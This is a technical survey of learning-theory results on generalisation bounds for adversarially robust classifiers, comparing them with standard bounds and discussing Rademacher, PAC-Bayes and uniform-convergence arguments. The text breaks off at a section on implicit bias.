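# Robust and standard generalisation bounds: real differences in learning and artefacts of proof

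## Robust error, standard error and the two generalisation gaps

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as an object's name to a photograph, and a learning algorithm chooses that function by fitting labelled examples. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse the classifier can do on fresh examples than on the ones it learned from. Mathematicians have proved such bounds for ordinary classifiers since the early 1970s, and since about 2018 for robust classifiers, which must still give the right answer when somebody tampers with the input. The bounds for robust classifiers have mostly been larger. Researchers have needed most of a decade to separate the part of this difference that arises because robustness makes learning harder from the part that came from weak proofs.

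### Adversarial perturbations and the two errors

This kind of tampering drew wide attention through image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a network misclassify images by applying a barely perceptible change, which they found by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could make a different network, trained on a different part of the data, misclassify the images too. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described such inputs as the result of small worst-case perturbations and used them as training data.

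A proof about robustness must first specify what the adversary (whoever picks the altered input) may do. The perturbation set U(x) contains the inputs the adversary may substitute for x. For images, the usual choice is every input within distance ε of x in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each pixel value change by at most ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this set as a rough approximation of the images that look the same as x to a person, and left better approximations to later work.

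Suppose that examples (x, y), an input with its label, come independently from some unknown distribution. A classifier f then has two error rates:

- standard error: err(f) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y;
- robust error: rob(f) = the probability that f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in U(x).

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define robust and standard error this way. The adversary can change the input but not the correct label. If U(x) contains only x, the two errors are equal, so ordinary learning is the special case in which the adversary cannot change the input. As long as U(x) contains x, robust error is at least as large as standard error. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the difference the boundary error, which is the probability that f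 gets x right but gives a different answer at some point within ε of x.

A classifier's robust error can be 1 even when its standard error is 0. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.1, the interval is divided into ten strips of width 0.1 whose true labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has standard error 0, but its robust error is 1 because a shift of 0.1 can move practically any point into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, and no shift changes its answer, so both of its errors are 1/2.

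### Training against the adversary

A learner cannot compute rob(f), since it does not know the distribution. It can compute the training version rob_n(f), the share of the n training examples on which the adversary could make f err. Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) picks the model in a given class with the smallest rob_n(f). The analogous rule for standard error is empirical risk minimisation.

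Adversarial training is the practical approximation to RERM. It replaces the count of mistakes with a smooth loss and solves a nested problem. The inner problem is to find the perturbation in U(x) that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss at that perturbation. Mądry and colleagues handled the inner problem with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps in the direction that increases the loss and moves the input back into U(x) whenever it leaves. For a handful of images, they restarted this search from 100,000 random points each, and the final loss values clustered tightly with no outliers. This is decent evidence that the search gets close to the worst case, although they acknowledged that isolated worse points might exist. Because an attack can miss perturbations that cause mistakes, it can underestimate the robust error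 on the examples tested but cannot overestimate it.

### Two gaps, and several other things called a gap

The standard gap is err(f) − err_n(f), test error minus training error. The robust gap is rob(f) − rob_n(f). von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, say that a classifier generalises well when the difference between its true and training error is small, and warn that such a classifier may still have a large error. In an extreme case, the strip classifier above has a robust gap of 0 but is useless against the adversary, because its robust error is 1 on both the training set and fresh data.

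The literature also uses the word "gap" for other quantities, and confusing them leads to errors in arguments about robustness. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) study what they call the "cross generalization gap", which is an adversarially trained model's test loss on clean data minus that of an ordinarily trained model. This gap does not involve training error. They analysed linear classifiers on data from two Gaussian classes with means at +μ and −μ in every coordinate. When ε is smaller than μ, the gap first grows with the number of examples and later shrinks to zero. When ε is larger than μ, the gap grows with every added example and levels off at a positive value.

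Chen and colleagues use the loss −y⟨w, x⟩ for a weight vector w. An ℓ∞ adversary can raise this loss by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights, whatever the example. The increase is therefore the same in training and test loss, and it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. So for each fixed w in this model, the robust gap in loss equals the standard gap, and both shrink as data accumulates, even while the cross gap widens.

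Robustness can also reduce standard accuracy, even with unlimited data. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a distribution in which one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others are each weakly correlated with it. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% standard accuracy, but an adversary with a small ε can reverse all of them at once. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99% standard accuracy on this distribution has at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Its loss of about four points of standard accuracy is due to the distribution, so more examples will not remove it. With unlimited data, training and test error agree for either classifier, so both generalisation gaps are zero even though this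 loss remains.

The word "gap" has other uses too. *Robust Alignment* (2026) uses it for the difference between standard and robust generalisation error, and Schmidt and colleagues use it for the difference in how many examples standard and robust learning need. The number of examples needed, called the sample complexity, is relevant to generalisation bounds because a bound on a gap usually converts into a number of examples sufficient for a target error α. But a difference in sample complexity is a count of examples, so it is not directly comparable with a difference between two error rates.

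### Uniform convergence and how to measure a class

For a model fixed in advance, the same sampling bound holds for robust and standard error. The model either classifies an example correctly under every allowed perturbation or does not, so rob_n(f) is an average of n independent zeros and ones, like err_n(f). By Hoeffding's inequality, either one is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.4 percentage points.

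A learner picks its model after seeing the data, and may well pick one that looks good by luck. The classical remedy is uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability, training error is within some τ of true error for every model in the class at once. This guarantee is enough to justify RERM. The chosen model's robust error is at most its training robust error plus τ. Its training robust error is no higher than that of the best model in the class, which is at most the best model's true robust error plus τ. The chosen model's robust error is therefore within 2τ of the best model's. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, names this argument as the usual theoretical defence of adversarial training. Uniform convergence is sufficient but may be more than a learner needs, since some model in the class can have a very large gap between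 training and true error without the learner ever choosing it.

Any difference between standard and robust bounds of this type must then come from how rich the class is. In the robust case, that class consists of worst-case losses over U(x). Four measures of richness recur in this literature.

The VC dimension v of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that label points positive to the right of some cut-off on a line have v = 1. They can give a single point either label, but they cannot label the left of two points positive and the right one negative. The concept goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) credits them with linking it to uniform convergence and empirical risk minimisation in 1971. Bounds based on v are distribution-free, meaning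 that they hold for every distribution and so have to cover the worst one.

Rademacher complexity does depend on the data. Attach a random sign σ_i = ±1 to each training example, find the model whose losses line up best with those signs, and average over the signs:

Rad = (1/n) · E[ max over f of Σ σ_i · loss(f; x_i, y_i) ].

The Rademacher complexity of a class, Rad, measures how well the class can match random signs, and so how well it can fit noise. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) states the standard theorem that, for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class has true loss at most its training loss plus 2·Rad + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n). The theorem also holds for robust loss if the largest loss over U(x) replaces the ordinary loss, in which case Rad becomes the adversarial Rademacher complexity.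 *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) records that the ordinary Rademacher complexity of binary classifiers is at most a constant times √(v/n). It can be much smaller on a benign distribution.

Covering numbers reduce an infinite class to a finite one. Making Hoeffding's inequality hold uniformly over a finite class of N models loosens the bound only slightly, because ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2N/δ). For an infinite class, the covering number is the size of the smallest finite set of functions such that every function in the class is close to one in the set. Dudley's integral turns covering numbers at different accuracies into a bound on Rademacher complexity. In the robust case, the finite set must approximate worst-case losses, which is harder because the worst perturbation changes with the model.

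PAC-Bayes bounds start from a probability distribution P over models, fixed before anyone sees the data. Training then produces another distribution Q, for example the learned weights plus random noise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average true error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + 2√( 2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1) ),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. To say something about a single network one must also show that the noise hardly alters its outputs.

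### From larger bounds to larger gaps

By about 2018, researchers had measured far larger generalisation gaps for robust error than for standard error, and the robust bounds were larger too. Yin and colleagues cite 96% robust accuracy in training but 47% in testing on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. According to *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the robust bounds for deep networks either applied to a substitute for the robust loss or had an extra factor of at least √h or √d, where h is the width of the network and d is the number of input dimensions.

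Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, took the measured gaps as a hint that training error may be a poorer guide to true error in the robust setting than in the standard one. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, spelled out and argued against the hypothesis that the extra factors and assumptions, which they call "mismatch terms", account for the larger gaps.

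The weak point of the hypothesis is that these bounds are only upper limits, so comparing them does not show which error gap is larger. Likewise, proving that Ann is under three metres tall and Bob is under four does not show who is taller. A mismatch term reflects a real feature of learning only if no better proof can remove it, and even then we have to ask which learners cannot avoid it.

Schmidt and colleagues show that for some Gaussian data, a single example is enough for low standard error, but low robust error at a fixed ε requires a number of examples that grows roughly as √d, whatever the algorithm or type of model.

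A term can also be necessary for one class of models or one way of training, and avoidable for others. The same paper has a second distribution, in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust than to become accurate. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 removes small perturbations, and it needs no more examples than standard learning does. Montasser and colleagues constructed a class with v = 1 on which any learner that must output a model from the class itself (a proper learner, such as RERM) can fail however much data it gets. An improper learner, which may output something else such as a majority vote of several models, succeeds on the same class.

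The remaining possibility is that the term was never needed and a better argument removes it. The 2019 guarantee for improper learners could require a number of examples exponential in v. In August 2026, Montasser reduced this to linear in v, the same order as for ordinary learning, and a month later Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) did the same in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. Both proofs use majority votes over many RERM models, so they remove the exponential factor from the learning problem, but proper learners still fail.

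The linear rate also does not contradict the Gaussian example. A distribution-free rate has to cover the hardest distribution, and standard learning already needs many samples on its hardest distribution. Robustness can greatly increase the number of samples needed for a particular easy distribution without increasing the worst-case number.

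## How the tightness of a bound is judged

Suppose an ordinary classifier and a robust one both have a true generalisation gap of 0.05, and the best theorems guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 for the ordinary one and at most 10 for the robust one. Both bounds are correct, but the robust one is a hundred times larger even though the true gaps are equal. It is also useless, since no error rate exceeds 1. To interpret the difference between the bounds, we need to know how far each one lies above the true gap.

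Researchers can judge how tight a bound is in four ways. They can prove a matching lower bound, set ε to 0 and compare the result with the best standard bound, compute the bound for trained networks, or check whether the bound ranks trained networks correctly.

### Matching lower bounds

A lower bound is a theorem that some quantity is at least a certain size. If an upper bound grows as √(d/n) and a lower bound on the same quantity also grows as √(d/n), no proof can remove the √d from the upper bound. This is the only test that can show a mismatch term is necessary. Both bounds must be on the same quantity, though, and lower bounds in this literature concern three different things.

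Some lower bounds concern the worst model in a class. For example, Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound on Rademacher complexity for linear classifiers, which implies that training error can be a poor guide to true error for some model in the class. Other lower bounds concern the best possible learner. They show that with too few examples, every algorithm has an error above α on some distribution, and the √d result of Schmidt and colleagues for Gaussian data is an example. There is usually no theorem for a single trained model, but a held-out test set gives a good estimate of the gap between its training error and true error.

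A result about the worst model in a class does not carry over to the best learner, which may never choose that model or may choose one outside the class, as with the rounding classifier of Schmidt and colleagues. A result about the best learner also does not determine the gap of a particular model. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs the same classifier. Like any model fixed in advance, that classifier has a gap close to 0, even on a distribution where learning is provably hopeless. Conversely, even if one network has a robust gap of 50 points, another training method might find a network in the same class with a much smaller gap.

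### Setting ε to 0

At ε = 0 the robust and standard gaps are equal, so any extra √d that remains in a robust bound at this point comes from the proof. Xiao (2023) makes this comparison in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* and reports a robust bound that differs from the standard one only by a factor depending on ε.

The test is easy to apply but limited. A bound that fails it is loose at ε = 0 but may still be tight for positive ε, because the difficulty of learning can jump as soon as ε exceeds 0. For linear classifiers on inputs of unlimited size, multiplying every input by 1,000 turns an attack radius of 0.001 into a radius of 1, so a distribution-free bound has to be the same for every positive ε. Passing the test doesn't show that a bound is tight either. A bound equal to the standard one plus ε√d passes whether or not the √d is needed,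 and if the standard bound is very loose, the robust one is too.

### The value on a trained network

Anyone with a trained network can calculate a bound's value from the network's weights. Spectral bounds, which multiply together the largest stretching factor of each layer, give enormous values. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues got about 1.3 billion for a standard bound and 60 billion for their robust one.

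A vacuous bound is useless as a guarantee at that sample size, but its formula may still have the right factors. For example, a bound of 1,000·√(v/n) is vacuous for most practical n but has the right dependence on v and n. A small value doesn't prove that a theory is good either. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) point out in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that error on held-out data gives a sharp estimate of true error but explains nothing about why the network generalises.

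### Ranking trained networks

A numerically absurd bound might still be informative if it is larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps. The usual measure of this is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Each pair of trained networks scores +1 if the bound and the gap put the pair in the same order and −1 if they put it in opposite orders, and τ is the average over all pairs. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

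Multiplying a bound by a million leaves τ unchanged, so the test works even for vacuous bounds. For the same reason, it cannot assess some of the terms at issue here. A factor of √d is the same for every network trained on CIFAR-10, so no ranking study on that dataset can show whether the factor belongs in the bound.

Dziugaite and colleagues ran the test for standard training. They objected to an earlier study by Jiang and colleagues, which had averaged such correlations over many training settings, because an average hides failures. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and compared pairs that differed only in learning rate, width, depth, number of examples or dataset. For each of 24 measures, many of them derived from bounds, they recorded how often it was higher for the network with the smaller gap. Across 1.6 million comparisons, every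 measure ranked the networks wrongly every time for at least one change of setting. Most measures did well when the number of examples changed. Most did badly when depth changed, although a few PAC-Bayes measures did well in part of the range. Width was hard to test because only 328 of 4,000 changes in width altered the gap by more than random noise.

*Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) studies adversarial training using 1,344 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 of the pixel range. The networks differ in eight settings: architecture, training method, number of attack steps during training, optimiser, batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. The robust gaps ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. The table gives τ between the robust gap and some of the measures, first over all the networks and then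 averaged over groups with the same architecture.

| Measure | τ, all networks | τ, same architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on attacked training examples | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness on attacked training examples | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Size of the loss gradient with respect to the input | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Path norm (a sum over all routes through the network) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Product of the layers' Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 |
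| Distance of the weights from their starting point | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 |

The last row is a problem for spectral bounds, because their main ingredient, the product of spectral norms, has almost no relation to the robust gap. The correlation in the first row is strong partly because no network got above 65% robust accuracy on the test set, so any network that reached 100% in training had a gap of at least 35 points. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks with similar loss on attacked training examples, the input gradient predicted the gap best, with a τ of −0.35. It also remained predictive on more than 100 published models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks. But the correlations varied widely between training set-ups, and Kim and colleagues conclude that no measure estimates the gap perfectly. Some of the gaps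 may also be inaccurate, because they measured robustness with a ten-step attack and stronger attacks exist.

Later studies have made rankings look even less trustworthy. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained ResNet-50 on images of clothing and changed only the optimiser or its learning rate. Test error barely moved, but the path norm fell from around 100,000 to around 0.1 with one change and rose back above 100,000 with the next. A PAC-Bayes measure was more stable under such changes, but gave nearly the same values for an easy dataset as for a hard one. Zhang and Louis found that even the tightest existing bounds, which rely on compressing the network, failed their checks.

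*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), which tests measures on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, does not compute a single correlation over all its runs, because large changes of architecture can dominate it. *Flatness After All?* (2025) uses Kendall's τ to assess measures of the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, with three small architectures and three image datasets. These studies deal with ordinary generalisation gaps and image corruption, so neither repeats the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

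### When the best uniform-convergence bound is loose

Most of the bounds discussed so far rest on uniform convergence. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) proves that even the tightest possible bound of this type can be nearly vacuous for a model that generalises almost perfectly.

"Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning" reports an experiment on networks of depth L = 5 and width h = 1,024, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST with a weight update after every example. As the number of training examples n grew, test error fell roughly as n^−0.43. Two leading norm-based bounds on the same networks rose at least as fast as n^0.68, because the norms in their numerators grew with n. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so this growth does not happen under all training settings.

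The natural fix is to shrink the class until it contains only models that the algorithm would output. In the extreme case, this means discarding a small fraction of unlucky training sets and keeping only the models learned from the rest. Nagarajan and Kolter built an example in which even this fails.

Each input in the example has a few signal coordinates that determine its label, and about d noise coordinates drawn from a Gaussian with variance 32/d, where d is far larger than n. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step. Its noise weights are then the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Multiply the classifier's score by the true label, so that a positive result means a correct answer:

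- On a fresh example, the signal contributes 4 and the noise contributes a random amount of typical size 32√(n/d), which is small. The classifier is almost always right.
- On a training example, the signal contributes 4 and the example's own noise adds about 32, because that noise is part of the weights. The classifier is right again.
- On a training example whose noise has been reversed in sign, the total is about 4 − 32 = −28. The classifier is wrong, and it is wrong on every example in the reversed training set.

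Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform-convergence bound may exclude a small share of training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every model, and it cannot exclude the reversed partner of nearly every set. It must therefore cover the model learned from the original set and evaluated on the reversed set, where the model's error is 1 although its true error is close to 0. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the actual gap is at most α, while the tightest uniform-convergence bound is at least 1 − α.

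The problem arises when training error is higher than true error, which would not be a concern in practice. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but they show that existing PAC-Bayes bounds, usually presented as one-sided, have the same limitation. The effect also occurs beyond linear models. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to separate two concentric spheres, and it misclassified a similar "bad" dataset even as its test error fell with more data.

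In robust learning, a lower bound on the generalisation gap of the worst model in a class can be correct and still be far above the gap of the model that training produces. This can happen even with the smallest sensible class.

Several replies defend a narrower form of uniform convergence. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) compares the learned model with a surrogate that behaves similarly but belongs to a class better suited to uniform convergence. In linear regression, for example, the surrogate is the model that the same algorithm would learn if the training labels had no noise. The paper applies uniform convergence to the surrogate and separately bounds the differences between the surrogate and the learned model.

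*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) suggests covering only models with zero training error. This removes the troublesome case above, since a model that misclassifies the whole reversed set does not have zero error on that set. In *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, Yang, Bai and Mei (2021) calculated the classical bound and the zero-training-error version exactly for networks whose first layer is random and fixed. They found a setting in which the classical bound diverges but the zero-training-error version still gives a useful limit. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) develops the same idea.

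*Optimistic Rates* (2021) extends it to models with some training error, building on bounds of the form

true error − training error ≤ roughly √(training error) · Rad + Rad².

When the training error is zero, only the Rad² term in the bound remains, which is much smaller than Rad when Rad is small. For linear regression, *Optimistic Rates* gets the constants exactly right. These replies show that uniform convergence can work when applied carefully, but they prove this for standard rather than robust error, and in models much simpler than deep networks.

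Gastpar and colleagues prove a broader limit that does not depend on uniform convergence. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every algorithm and every distribution. If n is at most v/2, as is usual for large networks, any formula that uses only the training set, the learned model and the class is off by at least about 1/8 for a large share of algorithms and distributions. Gastpar and colleagues think the result covers spectral and many other norm-based bounds, though they note that other readings are possible. The limit does not apply to formulas that also use assumptions about the distribution or the training algorithm. A general-purpose bound for a large network can therefore be loose for reasons unrelated to robustness.

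Work from 2026 tries to escape by giving each trained model its own complexity. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the standard gap of a fully connected network is at most of the order of

√( (1/n) · Σ over layers of (width of the layer + width of the layer before) · r ),

where r is the effective dimension of the features entering the layer, roughly the number of directions in which they really vary. A wide layer costs little if its features vary in only a few directions. In Li and Xu's experiments the bound was orders of magnitude tighter than older ones and fell as networks grew. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most layers had an effective dimension near zero. The version of the theorem that holds unconditionally involves the unknown data distribution. To compute the bound from the training set alone, one needs a further condition on the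 features, and Li and Xu leave open how to verify it.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, take a different approach and prove a standard bound that shrinks as the average distance from an input to the decision boundary grows. Their bound is still uniform over a class, and they say it is unknown whether it avoids the problem that Nagarajan and Kolter identified.

### Non-vacuous robust bounds for randomised networks

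*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) gives bounds below 1 on the standard error of networks exactly as their developers trained them. The existing robust bounds below 1 apply to altered models or to a weaker adversary.

Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, weakened the adversary by drawing the perturbation at random, from a distribution centred on the output of an attack, instead of using the worst one. They bounded the error of a weighted vote among decision trees. When trained against the attack to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, the vote misclassified 2.1% of the randomly perturbed test images, and the bound was 6.5%. In a stricter version, the adversary draws 100 perturbations and succeeds if any of them causes an error. The error was then 2.5% and the bound 14.3%. Both of these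 error rates are at most the true robust error, so an upper bound on either is not an upper bound on robust error. To get one, they need an extra term for how much the random perturbations differ from the worst ones, and this term is very hard to estimate in practice.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) keep the worst-case adversary, who can move an input by up to ε in Euclidean distance, but change the network. They draw its weights at random from a learned Gaussian distribution Q. They also smooth its answers by having it classify many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added and taking the most frequent label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, a known theorem guarantees that no perturbation within ε can change the answer. They therefore count an error whenever the label is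 wrong or the margin is too small. This count is never lower than the true number of robust errors, and they can estimate it by sampling, without searching for the worst perturbation. They then use a PAC-Bayes bound to limit the expected rate of these errors on fresh data, based on the count on training data.

The resulting bounds were below 1 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and only slightly above the certified error on held-out images. The gap between training error and bound was about the same for both networks, although the CIFAR-10 network had 41 million parameters and the MNIST network had 4.8 million. Adversarial training made the networks more robust without widening this gap much. This surprised Mustafa and colleagues, who had expected the harder training task to produce a larger gap.

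These guarantees hold for the average over random weights, after smoothing, and not for the single fixed network that a developer would normally use. They cover Euclidean perturbations but not the ℓ∞ perturbations used in most image benchmarks. The starting distribution P also has to come from training on data, because on CIFAR-10 a P chosen without data led to networks no better than random guessing. Training and certifying one CIFAR-10 model took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The small gap between training and test error is good evidence about smoothed random networks, but it does not show how much of the gap in ordinary adversarially trained networks comes from robustness itself.

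## Linear classifiers: the factor of input dimension

For most classes of model, no formula gives the worst perturbation of an input, so the robust loss is hard to analyse. Linear classifiers are an exception. A linear classifier multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, adds the results and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total, w·x. The robust bound for these classifiers contains a power of the input dimension d that the standard bound lacks. A lower bound of the same size shows that this factor is necessary, but in a narrower sense than it first appears.

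### The worst-case margin

The margin of an example is y(w·x), the score multiplied by the true label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Suppose the adversary may change every coordinate of x by up to ε. To lower the margin as far as possible, it shifts each coordinate by the full ε, downwards where y·w_j is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each shift costs the classifier ε|w_j|, so the worst-case margin is

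y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, derive the formula for any ℓp attack. The adversary subtracts ε‖w‖_p*, where ‖w‖_p* is the dual norm of w and 1/p + 1/p* = 1. The dual norm is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the score. A Euclidean attack (p = 2) moves x straight towards the decision boundary and subtracts ε‖w‖₂. An ℓ1 attack, which limits the total change over all coordinates, does best by changing only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. In every case the amount subtracted depends on w but not on the example.

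### The extra term in the Rademacher complexity

Putting the worst-case margin into the definition of Rademacher complexity gives

E[ max over w of ( w·u − ε·s·‖w‖_p* ) ],

where u is the average of σ_i·y_i·x_i over the training examples and s is the average of the random signs σ_i. Without the second part, this is the standard complexity. The average s is typically about 1/√n in size and is as likely to be negative as positive. When it is negative, classifiers with a large dual norm fit the signs better. When it is positive, the class can avoid the penalty by using small weights. On average, the second part therefore adds at most ε/(2√n) times the largest dual norm in the class.

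If the class contains all weight vectors with ‖w‖_r ≤ W, the largest dual norm is W·max(d^(1−1/p−1/r), 1). For ℓ∞ attacks and a limit on the Euclidean norm (r = 2), this is W√d. A vector of d equal weights of size W/√d reaches this maximum, since its Euclidean norm is W but its absolute weights add up to W√d. If the limit is on the ℓ1 norm instead, the sum cannot exceed W and the factor of √d disappears.

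The papers by Khim and Loh and by Yin and colleagues differ much more in tone than in mathematics. Khim and Loh limited the dual norm directly. Their extra term is εM/(2√n), where M is the largest dual norm allowed, so d does not appear, and they concluded that perturbations have a somewhat limited effect on generalisation. Yin and colleagues studied ℓ∞ attacks and limited ‖w‖_r to at most W, so the same term becomes order εW·d^(1−1/r)/√n. They also proved a lower bound of that order, and took the result as evidence that robust generalisation can be hard.

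Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result to every p and r, with explicit constants. Write Rad for the standard complexity and A for εW·max(d^(1−1/p−1/r), 1)/(2√n). Then

max(Rad, A/√2) ≤ adversarial Rad ≤ Rad + A.

The upper and lower bounds differ by at most a factor of about 2.4, so no better proof can remove the power of d from the adversarial Rademacher complexity. The lower bound uses symmetry. Reversing all the random signs leaves the average unchanged, as does replacing w by −w, so the penalty could also enter the formula with a plus sign. Averaging the plus and minus versions cancels the penalty and leaves the standard complexity. Averaging a different pair cancels w·u and leaves the penalty. The adversarial complexity is at least as large as each of these remainders.

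The factor of d disappears whenever 1/p + 1/r ≥ 1. This condition holds when the attack and the limit on the weights are both Euclidean, so robustness then adds a term to the bound but no dependence on dimension. The √d comes from combining an attack that can change every coordinate with a limit that lets the weights spread over every coordinate. Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the ℓr norm of the weights with r ≤ p*, which for ℓ∞ attacks means the ℓ1 norm.

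### The size of the term on CIFAR-10

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual attack radius is ε = 8/255, so ε√d is about 1.74.

The natural comparison is with the Euclidean length B of an image, because the standard complexity under a Euclidean limit is at most WB/√n. An image with every value at 0.5 is a reasonable approximation of a typical one, since the average colour value in CIFAR-10 is a little under 0.5. Its length is 0.5 × 55.4 ≈ 27.7. With the factor of ½ from the upper bound, robustness adds 0.87·W/√n to a standard bound of 27.7·W/√n, an increase of about 3%.

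The increase is small because an image's length also grows with √d. The length is √d times the typical size of the image's values, so the dimension cancels from the ratio ε√d/B, leaving 0.031 divided by 0.5. Switching to a scale of 0 to 255 multiplies both numbers by 255, so the ratio stays the same. Subtracting the average colour first does change the ratio. If the remaining values have a typical size of 0.25, the length falls to about 14 and the increase doubles to about 6%. The deep-network bound of Xiao and colleagues also contains ε√d, because it replaces B with the greatest length of an attacked image, which is at most B + ε√d.

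The attack can do harm even when the extra term is small. Subtracting ε‖w‖₁ may turn most margins negative, but it does so on the training data too, so the attack mostly raises the training error rather than the generalisation gap.

### What the lower bound leaves open

Yin and colleagues argue that Rademacher complexity matches, up to constant factors, the largest gap of any model in a class. If so, a lower bound on the complexity would mean that some linear classifier has a robust gap that grows with √d. This inference can fail, because the adversary subtracts the same amount, ε‖w‖₁, from a classifier's margin on every data point. Under the linear loss of Chen and colleagues, for example, this amount cancels between training and test loss, so every classifier's robust gap equals its standard gap in any dimension. The adversarial complexity still contains √d, because it multiplies this amount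 by the average of the random signs, which is rarely exactly zero.

Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, measures the complexity of a class by how much its losses can change when an input moves. By this measure, robust linear models are no more complex than ordinary ones, because the attack only shifts their losses.

Practical losses are not linear, so the shift can affect the gap. The ramp loss, which is common in bounds of this kind, is 1 for margins up to 0, falls linearly to 0 at some positive margin, and stays at 0 after that. Suppose no input is longer than B, so that no ordinary margin exceeds WB. If ε‖w‖₁ is at least WB, the attack reduces every margin to 0 or below, so the classifier's loss is 1 in both training and testing and its gap is 0. Such classifiers add nothing to the complexity, because the classifier with all weights zero has the same constant loss. For the others, ε‖w‖₁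 is below WB, so the extra term is at most WB/(2√n). The complexity term in the robust bound is therefore at most one and a half times its standard counterpart, WB/√n, in any dimension.

So the √d is necessary in the complexity of the worst-case margins, but not in a bound on the gap in ramp loss. Neither result determines the gap of the trained classifier. The √d depends on the weights being evenly spread, and the trained classifier's weights may not be spread that way.

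### The norm that the optimiser controls

These bounds assume that somebody has chosen a norm and a limit W, but often nobody has. If many weight vectors classify every training example robustly, the optimiser returns one of them. Its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others is called implicit bias.

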